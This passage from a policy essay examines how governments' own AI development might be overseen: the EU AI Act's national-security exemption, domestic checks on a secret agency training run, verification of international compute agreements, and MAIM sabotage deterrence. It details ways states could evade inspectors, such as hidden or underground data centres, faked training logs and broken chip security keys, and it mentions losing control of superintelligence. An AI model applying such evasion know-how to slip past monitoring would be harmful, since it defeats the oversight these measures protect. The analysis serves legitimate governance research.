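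Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who holds the office, has so far used milder means. Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, described a "soft approach to enforcement" to a working group of the European Parliament. Before the prohibitions took effect in February 2025, his office wrote to the institutions and asked them to check their own AI practices, stop any prohibited ones and report back. None reported any. His office also surveyed potentially high-risk systems, using information the institutions volunteered, and found most of them in employment and in the field of freedom, security and justice. His staff have visited the border agency Frontex and the police agency Europol. These are the first steps of a new supervisor that is still recruiting, and the institutions' self-assessments are weak evidence that they had no prohibited practices. Still, the EU has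 named an outside authority for its own agencies and given it the power to punish them, which the US memorandum on agency AI does not do.

Neither article helps against an agency that successfully invokes the Act's national security exemption. The La Quadrature judgment is the main guide to whether a court would accept such a claim without examining it. France and Belgium had required telecommunications companies to keep data on who communicated with whom, when and from where, for practically all users. Nine governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states alone. The CJEU rejected this argument, holding that a state defines its own security interests, but "the mere fact" that a measure serves national security does not exempt it from EU law.

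The judges then said that the EU directive on electronic privacy applies when a state gathers the data by imposing duties on companies, so the courts can test such a measure against it. If an intelligence service collects the data itself without imposing such duties, the directive does not apply, but national law, including the constitution, and the European Convention on Human Rights still do.

Where the directive applies, a security claim has to meet specific conditions, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) summarises. A government may order companies to keep everyone's data only if it faces a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, and a court or an independent body must be able to review it with binding effect. The judges thus allowed very intrusive measures, but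 the government does not have the final say on whether the conditions for them are met.

While the AI Act was still a draft, campaigners tried to use the judgment to narrow its national security exemption. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* argued that nobody can tell in advance which technology will serve only national security. It cited the spyware Pegasus, which its maker sold for security purposes but police forces allegedly used too. The group wanted any exemption to pass a test of strict necessity and proportionality, but legislators kept a broad exemption.

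The judgment probably helps less with the AI Act than the campaigners hoped. The CJEU contrasted the privacy directive with an older data protection directive, which had excluded security activities regardless of who carried them out. The AI Act's exemption also applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it resembles the older, broader exclusion. A court could still examine whether a system serves "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes. If it does, the Act does not apply, and a claimant would have to rely on national law or human rights law.

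### One training run and six instruments

To see how the instruments would work together, suppose a US defence agency trains a model with slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a classified programme. A federal law requires every developer, including agencies, to notify a cleared supervisor before a run of this size and to test the model afterwards. The agency does neither. It keeps the model for internal research at first, but a year later starts using it to analyse intelligence on people in the United States.

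Under the earlier assumptions about 2023 hardware, the run takes 100,000 chips and about 29 days, or roughly 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $140 million, around 0.2% of the $76.5 billion Congress appropriated for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2024. The agency could hide that amount in a larger computing contract. Buying the chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $3 billion, which is much harder to overlook.

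| Instrument | Catches the run if | Misses the run if |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before deployment | the agency uses the model in a protected area, here a year after training | the agency only trains and tests the model, or uses it solely abroad |
| Budget control | the agency asks for money to buy the chips | the agency rents chips under a general computing budget |
| Inspector general or audit office | auditors know of the programme and obtain its computing records | the secretary stops the inquiry, or nobody tells the auditors that the programme exists |
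| Cleared court | the agency obeys a duty to apply before training, or someone brings the matter to the judges | the agency does not apply and no claimant knows enough to complain |
| Disclosure by staff | an engineer recognises the breach and trusts the reporting route | few people know the size of the run, or they fear retaliation |
| Personal liability | a prosecutor learns of the run and is free to bring charges | the attorney general declines to prosecute, or the president pardons the officials |

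Of these measures, only budget control and a duty to apply to a court would normally work before training starts, and an agency can evade both by renting chips and not telling the court. The law could close much of this gap by requiring the company that rents out the chips to report large training runs to the same cleared supervisor, who could then compare the company's reports with the agency's. An agency with its own data centre would escape this check, but it would first have to get the purchase approved in its budget.

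The AI Act would not cover a defence agency in an EU member state if it trained the model exclusively for military purposes, so national law would have to provide all six instruments.

### Secrecy, prosecutors and speed

Sceptics can object that an agency controls what its overseers learn. Security clearances only partly solve this problem, because a cleared judge or auditor still has to know which programme to ask about. But supervisors can apply a compute threshold using only records of chips and running time, and reports from suppliers and staff give them a source that the agency does not control. Staff may become a weaker source if AI systems take over more of the work of training new models, because fewer people will know about a run and be able to report it.

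Criminal penalties may be hard to enforce against officials in the United States, because federal prosecutors answer to an attorney general whom the president can dismiss, and the president can pardon federal offences. A determined president could therefore protect officials who broke the law on his orders. Congress could pass a law creating prosecutors with some independence, as it has done before. Under the earlier law, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1988 and Congress let lapse in 1999, a special panel of federal judges appointed these prosecutors at the attorney general's request. The Court has since become more hostile to limits on the president's power to dismiss officials, so it might strike down a new law of this kind. The stronger answer is that most other means of enforcement do not need a prosecutor. Congress can withhold money, and a judge can stop a contract. Officials and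 vendors also risk prosecution by the next administration, within the usual limitation period of five years, if no pardon covers them.

The last objection is that Congress is too slow. O'Keefe concedes that gridlock and polarisation are reasonable concerns, and his default ban makes them more serious, since an agency could not deploy a useful system if Congress failed to vote. He would reduce the delay by letting agencies develop prototypes freely and by having Congress approve routine changes, such as security updates, together with the system. Congress could then extend a deployment in stages as it gained confidence. He does not say what should happen in a sudden crisis, but European surveillance law suggests an answer. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, authorities may start collecting real-time data about terrorism suspects in urgent cases if a binding review follows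 promptly. An AI law could similarly allow an emergency deployment that expires unless Congress or a court confirms it within a few weeks.

The objection is weaker for training. A notice that states the planned compute and the site takes little time to write, and the agency does not have to wait for a reply. A requirement to pass safety tests before the run continues would cause more delay, and a government that believes it is in a race will resist it more strongly.

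## The case for an international agreement with verification

The basic argument for an international agreement is that a government afraid of losing a race might accept limits on its own laboratories if it could see that its rival had accepted them too. In an assurance problem, verification can give each state the confidence to hold back. Supporters add that the chips, buildings and power supply behind large-scale AI are hard to hide, and that the chips come from very few companies. According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

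Three groups have worked out in detail how such an agreement could function. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American think tank RAND, describes six layers of verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines which agreements states could verify, and when. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has published a survey of mechanisms, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), and a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Miles Brundage worked on both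 the RAND and Oxford reports, and Aaron Scher worked on the Oxford report and both MIRI documents, so the groups' shared conclusions are weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

### How likely detection has to be

Inspectors will miss some breaches, so it matters how many they can afford to miss. Suppose that a state gains *G* from a breach that nobody detects and loses *L* from one that somebody does, both compared with keeping the agreement. (*L* is the cheat's penalty here, not the shared loss from racing in the earlier games.) If the chance of detection is *p*, a breach is worth

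(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

on average. Cheating does not pay when this is below zero, which means that

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 30, a detection chance of just over 25% is enough. If the gain rises to 90 and the penalty stays the same, the chance must exceed 75%.

A government that expects advanced AI to decide the balance of power puts *G* higher still, and the bar approaches 100%, so an agreement is hardest to enforce when states consider the technology decisive. But *G* also depends on how dangerous the technology seems to the cheat. A government that expects to lose control of a superintelligence gains little from building one in secret, so it needs less deterring. Two governments that interpret the same evidence differently will therefore need different amounts of inspection.

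The formula assumes that the other states find the breach before the cheating state benefits from it. If they find it only after that state has trained the model and used it, the state keeps most of the gain, and the penalty may be too small to deter cheating even if detection is certain. This is why negotiators care about timely detection, meaning detection early enough for a response to prevent the benefit. The other states must also be willing to respond. If they act on only 80% of the breaches they find, inspectors have to find about 94% of all breaches to meet a threshold of 75%.

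An agreement can lower the threshold by raising *L*. Belfield proposes letting only compliant states import the most advanced AI chips, so a state that broke the rules would lose its supply.

### One agreement from declaration to response

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP unless both approve. The agreement covers armed forces and intelligence services as well as companies. Each country owns 500,000 AI chips of the kind assumed earlier, and a run at that limit takes about 69 million chip-hours on such chips.

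Baker and colleagues break verification of such a rule into four questions. Did the declared work happen as described? Did it comply with the rule? Are the known data centres doing anything else? Does the state have data centres or large stocks of chips that inspectors don't know about? A state that wants to cheat will exploit the question inspectors are least able to answer, so strong answers to the other three do not make up for a weak one.

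Each state first declares its AI chips, their owners and the data centres that hold them. This gives the other side figures to check, though a declaration proves nothing by itself. It also reveals where a state keeps its computing power, including what its military uses. Baker and colleagues think states could accept this, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Declarations need no new technology, but a government needs a domestic law that makes companies and agencies report their chips.

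The two states then check the declarations against chip makers' sales records and what inspectors find on site. Suppose one state has secretly moved 10,000 of its declared chips elsewhere, enough to complete a forbidden run in less than ten months. Inspectors who look for 150 chips picked at random from the list have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Sampling the list cannot reveal chips that the state never declared, so the sales records are just as important.

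Reconciliation proves that the declared chips exist and are where the state says they are. Inspectors see the layout of a data centre, but they do not need its code or data. Managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets, can restrict what else they see. In nuclear arms control, for example, representatives of the host state accompany inspectors the whole time. Scher and Thiergart judge that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Timing a chip's responses to servers around the world could also verify its location remotely, but a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the responses.

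Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one (inference). Each data centre therefore logs its work, including the code, the data and the resulting models. The operator keeps the log and gives the inspectors cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that fix the contents of a file without revealing them. If the operator later alters the log, it no longer matches the commitments.

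An operator could also leave a job out of the log. To detect this, inspectors estimate the total work the chips did, for example from their power use, and subtract the declared work. In a year, 500,000 chips provide about 4.4 billion chip-hours. A forbidden run spread over the whole year would take up only 1.6% of them, so the estimate has to be more accurate than that. If it is, inspectors can use it to rule out a large undeclared run while learning little more than how busy the data centre was.

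This step is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect measurements taken outside the chip to be imprecise, and work on the devices has only begun. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws, including during training episodes hidden in what the operator declared as ordinary use of a model. That is the right test, but an H200 on a test bench is very different from a data centre whose owner is trying to cheat. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far only a schematic design, that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world in a way both sides can trust.

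Inspectors next check whether the log is true by re-running random segments of the logged training on hardware that both sides trust. If 1% of the segments are false, re-running 300 segments chosen at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one false one. A re-run normally reproduces the original result only approximately, and a cheat may use this margin to fake a log of training that never took place. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors need further tests to catch such fakes.

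Re-running training proves that a declared model came from the declared code and data. Inspectors can then test the model, but MIRI's *Summary* of its mechanisms report warns that such tests still lag behind what models can do, so a dangerous model may pass. In principle, re-running reveals only whether the check passed or failed. Harack and colleagues propose doing it in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where neither can read the other's data.

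Nobody has built a neutral data centre of this kind, but part of the technology exists. Confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips, lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's. Harack (2026) reports in *AI Verification* that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this. He considers the method good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. The partners in the demonstration wanted it to succeed, so it provides little evidence of how the method would work between rivals.

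All of this concerns chips that inspectors know about. To search for others, states can draw on the ten methods that Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort by the cooperation they need:

- States can use five methods without the suspected state's consent: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
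- Three methods need the suspected state's permission: inspections of data centres, of chip factories and of AI developers.
- Two methods depend on rules for how manufacturers design chips: automatic location tracking, and automatic reports when someone uses a chip for an unauthorised purpose.

States already use the first five methods for other purposes, and some have a good record. In 2016, for instance, a US financial regulator settled a case against Merrill Lynch for $415 million after three whistleblowers came forward. The regulator later paid them $83 million. Wasil and colleagues also describe how a state could evade each of the five methods. It could put a data centre underground, release its heat into a large body of water, place it inside a power plant, buy through shell companies or use older chips. A search therefore can't prove that no hidden site exists, but each one that finds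 nothing should make the other side somewhat more confident that there is none. A search can also expose secrets unrelated to AI, if inspectors ask to enter what turns out to be an ordinary military base.

When inspectors find something suspicious, the parties need an agreed response, since an unexplained rise in power use may have an innocent cause. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips or a partial penalty. For a serious breach, the other side could stop complying itself, impose sanctions or export controls, or as a last resort attack the data centre. To justify its response, a state may have to show third countries its evidence, which could expose a spy or a tapped line.

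Most of these responses need no new technology. Some proposals go further and would build a lock into the chips to block forbidden work. Such a lock would deter well, but whoever controlled it could shut down a rival's economy. Baker and colleagues would therefore require several parties to approve each use of the lock.

### Layers that back each other up

Baker and colleagues do not expect any single method to be reliable. They group the methods into six layers, each of which could in principle be enough on its own to answer all four questions.

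| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | States may break the features, and many existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, combined with re-running | The measurements are imprecise and the methods of analysis unfinished |
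| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches | A small and loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Staff contradict each other or the declaration | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Third countries can hardly check the evidence |

Several weak layers of verification can together detect most breaches. If three layers each detect 40% of breaches and fail independently, at least one of them detects a given breach in 78% of cases, which is above the 75% threshold from the earlier example. With six such layers, 21% each would be enough. But the layers are only partly independent. A state that picks a small team and watches it closely weakens whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence at the same time. One layer can also protect another, because a state needs engineers to tamper with chips or sensors, and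 any of those engineers might reveal it.

The three layers that rely on people are closest to ready. Large AI projects have involved many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. These companies had no reason to keep their projects small, so a secret programme would probably involve fewer people. Automation will reduce the number further, although people will still have to build and maintain the data centres.

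The chips' own security features could provide the most exact evidence because they record the work directly, but such features have a poor security record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had passed a demanding certification. For 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and related functions. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the protected areas inside AI chips need more research before regulators or treaty inspectors can rely on them.

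### When the technology would be ready

Harack and colleagues estimate how well states could verify different kinds of agreement, first with mid-2025 technology and then after five years of serious effort.

| Type of agreement | Example | In 2025 | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
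| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources | Working jointly towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to emergencies in data centres | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Limiting what they may train or run | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Limiting AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

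These estimates rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues suppose that developers can spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms quickly reduce the compute needed for a given capability. They also assume that militaries and intelligence services use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover in detail. A "yes" under these conditions is a strong claim, but it is still a forecast about systems nobody has built. The five years start only when serious efforts do, and in April 2026 Harack wrote that these still had to begin.

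The last row of the table is important for rules on government agencies. A limit on training in a military data centre may become verifiable, but a limit on the software inside a drone probably won't. Harack and colleagues blame both technical obstacles and political sensitivity.

RAND and Oxford differ most over devices outside the chip. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install them in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues see unsolved problems in analysing the data, and point out that precise monitoring might take a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. They expect that cheats could get round both the chips' security features and the external devices until research makes substantial progress. The two groups differ partly over what counts as ready. A team may build a working sensor in months but need years to find out whether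 a hostile state can fool it, and the date when that testing finishes matters more for deterrence than the date when the sensor is built.

They also weigh human evidence differently. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three full layers of verification that states could use at short notice, though they call their reliability unclear. Harack and colleagues would use staff as a supplement, because human inspectors and informants may leak secrets or be unreliable.

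Scher and Thiergart are as cautious as RAND about technology, and say that the vast majority of the mechanisms still need years of research. They estimate that engineers could probably design and test one device, a secure processor that monitors an AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure, in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But they do not think states have to wait for any of this, because letting inspectors into a building can often replace the technology for proving remotely what the chips inside are doing.

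### How much access inspectors need

MIRI's draft treaty relies heavily on physical access. Scher and colleagues want to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, and they think that their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today. It would work as follows:

1. States may not train any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
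2. Anyone who owns more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, has to keep them in a monitored data centre.
3. Inspectors have continuous physical access to these data centres, at least at first, and check that the chips run only existing models or approved work.
4. States prohibit research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Interviews and whistleblowers help to enforce this.
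5. Parties respond to violations with sanctions and similar pressure and, if necessary, disrupt the project.

The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example. It is also less than the compute used to train several models that developers have already released, including DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They keep the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. The low limit is largely why they need so much access. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only about 0.016% of the annual chip-hours in the example, and power meters are unlikely to reveal such a small difference. The limit of 16 chips is consistent with the limit on training, since on the earlier assumptions 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

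If states do not trust the monitoring of a data centre, the draft lets them switch the chips off and verify that they stay off. This method is crude but available now. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), states would have to either show each other everything their chips do or disconnect them and let inspectors from a rival state confirm it. Owners of disconnected chips would lose the income from existing models as well as the ability to train new ones, which would make restraint much more expensive.

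RAND and Oxford try to avoid such intrusion in different ways. Baker and colleagues look only at activities that use thousands of chips for several months. This leaves universities and small companies alone, but a state could do smaller work unobserved. Harack and colleagues also want to cover small data centres and secret military uses, so they rely on computer code to carry out inspections. Both sides can read the code in advance and confirm that it will release only the result of the inspection, whereas a human inspector remembers what he has seen. They also suggest research on data centres built in containers, which inspectors could verify before an army moves them to an undisclosed place.

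*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements, including those from RAND, Oxford, MIRI, and Wasil and colleagues. Seven included on-site inspectors, but only three included re-running declared work, and only MIRI's draft treaty required states to move their chips into monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the proposals focused more on supervised chips than on hidden ones, and they expect the search for hidden sites to fail first if dangerous models come to need less compute.

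The disagreement about access leaves a defence laboratory with two unattractive options. Confidential methods would protect its secrets, but nobody has shown that they withstand a major power. On-site inspectors would provide better evidence now, but they would work for or report to the state that the laboratory is supposed to defend against. MIRI argues that governments will accept inspections once they believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist, that verification could leak sensitive information, and that the United States would give up its lead. A government that considers the danger moderate would find these drawbacks hard to justify, but it might accept a higher threshold and fewer inspections.

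### An international AI agency

Many proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Its inspectors check that states with civilian nuclear programmes do not divert material to weapons. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviews each of the agency's tools for lessons that might apply to AI, and Baker and colleagues borrow several of the tools. For example, the IAEA examines the design of a plant during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. An AI agency could do the same for data centres. It could also count chips as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material, and install tamper-evident cameras.

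Belfield proposes building an International AI Agency in stages. National AI safety institutes would first evaluate frontier models and develop their network. Governments would agree on safeguards at the international AI summits, and the agency would then monitor compliance and try out audits and inspections of data centres. It would also promote peaceful uses of AI and share their benefits, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. A separate chip agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would deny advanced chips to states whose regulation the agency had not certified.

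His incentive works best on states that import their chips. It works less well on the United States, which has used export controls to decide who gets the best chips, and on China, where Huawei designs its own. Belfield mainly wants certification to assure governments that companies are not carrying out secret or unsafe training runs, so a state whose law exempts its military could presumably be certified while an army laboratory trained models of any size. An agency that counts chips would cover the army too, provided that the agreement does not exempt military sites.

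The IAEA has weak powers over the strongest states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which civilian facilities to open to inspection, and the agency does not inspect their arsenals. An AI agency would need stronger inspection powers over the United States and China than the IAEA has, because the leading AI developers are in those two countries.

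The IAEA also depends on others for information and enforcement. It can ask to visit undeclared places, and most states have accepted a protocol that lets its inspectors do so at short notice. But it has no spies, and Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. When the agency finds that a state has not complied, its main response is to report the case to the UN Security Council. The United States and China can each veto a resolution there, so if either broke an AI agreement, the threat of penalties would have to come from the other party rather than the Council.

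This makes arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union a closer precedent than the IAEA. The two states inspected each other directly, and Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. MIRI's draft combines both models. A technical body coordinates the restrictions and inspections, while the United States and China form an Executive Council that governs the agreement and may later admit other states. The two countries can also verify each other's compliance on their own. Smaller states would have little say at first, but they could expect the United States and China to watch each other closely.

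## The case for enforcement by rival powers

A treaty between the United States and China would leave each of them to punish the other's breaches. Some strategists conclude that power keeps states within limits, whether or not they have signed a treaty. In their view, a strong state can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project or refuse to sell the rival chips. It could also keep the technology to itself or share it only with allies, so that no rival project gets started. None of this requires the rival's consent. But a state that enforces limits on others may see no reason to accept them for its own military and intelligence services.

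### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They assume that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons, and that a state that lost control of one could destroy everybody. Rivals would therefore rather disable such a project than wait for it to finish, and a government that expects this has less reason to start one.

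The United States and China would each make this threat and face it. The possible responses form a ladder:

1. A state spies on the rival's project to learn how far it has got.
2. It sabotages the project covertly, for example by interfering with a training run.
3. It attacks data centres or their power supply openly by cyber means.
4. It destroys data centres with conventional weapons.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

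The lower steps give the other government a chance to back down before anyone fires a missile. The arrangement is stable only if each government knows roughly what the other would do and why. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls on states to discuss which projects they would consider intolerable, make their AI work more transparent to each other, and not protect data centres so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

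The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why that logic does not carry over to a race for AGI. A state strikes first with nuclear weapons only if the prize is worth more than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of acting. With *I* = 10 and *D* = 100, the prize has to exceed 120 if the strike has an even chance of succeeding, and 1,000 if the chance is one in ten. The loser of a race to AGI could not retaliate, and it would suffer too if the winner lost control, so waiting does not make it safe.

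Hendrycks and Khoja answer this kind of objection by pointing out that under MAIM a rival stops the project before it succeeds, instead of retaliating afterwards. The United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme in much the same way. This is a good answer, but it means that MAIM depends on rivals noticing the project in time and being able to stop it.

### Unclear triggers, protected sites and escalation

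Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, AI progress usually comes in small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect a state to exploit this by "salami slicing", adding capability so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues' main trigger for an attack is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects that a state waiting for this point may have too little time to act. The state would also have to judge a foreign model's capabilities, which even the model's developers often fail to predict.

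Inspections would make the trigger easier to monitor, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to persuade states to allow them. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state would already need inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence in most projections. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. The comparison is weak because a rival gains little from causing a blackout in peacetime but, on Hendrycks and Khoja's own account, gains everything from superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly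 that early, limited sabotage can show a rival what won't be tolerated, though this takes time, and a very fast recursion might not leave enough.

Sabotage may also not work well enough to enforce a rule. Abecassis notes that developers monitor training closely and can restore an earlier version if a model is damaged. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them, although he calls this a limited sample. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could put data centres underground or spread training over many sites.

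Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, see a further problem. A state loses about as much by giving up a project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. If the prize is worth 90 and a failed attempt wastes 10, sabotage must succeed more than 90% of the time to meet the deterrence condition from the discussion of treaties.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and produce too much heat to go underground easily. They describe security at most AI laboratories as lax, and they think that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state that protected itself against all this would fall behind in the race, and its efforts would alert its rivals. They hope that MAIM can hold off superintelligence for some years, until states have a system they can verify. Delay would be enough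 for that purpose if governments used the time to negotiate. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM would become dangerously unstable once projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, because only the threat of missiles would remain.

Even a cyberattack could lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if the US government knows this, it can ignore their threats. A state that finds sabotage ineffective may start threatening targets unrelated to AI, and Abecassis considers such threats much more likely to escalate.

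Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race itself. They expect states to consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine for it, and they argue that an agreed escalation ladder makes the outcome more predictable. *Superintelligence Strategy* denies that it advocates attacks. Their defence depends on the forecast that states would consider sabotage anyway, and there is little evidence for that forecast so far. Abecassis pointed out in April 2025 that, apart from export controls, outside observers had not seen states threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects to stop them.

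Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assigns probabilities to the forecast, assuming the United States leads in AI. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The product is about 25%, which Delaney treats as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, however, the chance that attacks cause that delay is 42%, and 25% is the chance that they do and the United States also backs down. These inputs are one analyst's guesses, but they still make it hard to call MAIM the default outcome.

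Rehman's co-authors, Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller, want to make states less anxious about a rival's progress instead. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience, which they hope will deter conflict without disrupting American progress in AI. Their strategy conflicts with MAIM, which requires data centres to remain vulnerable. Resilience may well prevent a war, but it does not make any state comply with a limit on AI.

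MAIM has one advantage over domestic law, which is that a foreign rival has no reason to spare a project because an army runs it. The threat of Chinese sabotage could therefore restrain a Pentagon laboratory that no American court can reach. If asked who restrains the enforcing state, supporters of MAIM can answer that its rivals do. But this restraint would work only if the government left its own laboratory open to foreign attack, which its security services exist to prevent. It would also cover only projects that frighten other states, and a rival would have little reason to interfere if an agency used AI to monitor its own citizens. The intelligence services and cyber commands that carry out the sabotage would also become more important, and national AI laws tend to exempt them.

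### Control of the chip supply

Abecassis would set the trigger much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because both are easier to observe than a model's capabilities. Export controls already work at this stage without violence.

Under US rules, a company that wants to sell advanced AI chips to a restricted destination needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. The bureau can refuse the licence or attach conditions on who uses the chips and for what. A buyer may need a further licence to resell them abroad. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment, so a Taiwanese manufacturer may need US permission to supply a Chinese customer. A few other governments have similar power. The Netherlands, for instance, controls exports of the machines that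 print the most advanced chips.

A supplier state can use this power to slow a rival down or to make buyers follow a rule. Belfield proposes a chip agreement of the second kind, under which any state with certified AI regulation could import the best chips. He would start by giving each advanced chip a unique number in a registry, then record every change of owner and audit the records at random. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, export licences serve mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors, while sabotage deters the major powers.

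The United States came closest to a general system of conditions in January 2025, when the Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework divided the world into three groups and limited how many chips most countries could buy, with more generous terms for companies that met security standards. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before its main requirements took effect.

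Policy towards China has changed direction several times since then. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and that summer it agreed to let sales resume. In December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200. In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming it would refuse licences for chips of that class and began to decide case by case, with limits on volume and military use. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. The bureau can also change the requirements for a single exporter by sending an "is informed" letter, and according to HSF Kramer it has done this with Nvidia's sales to China.

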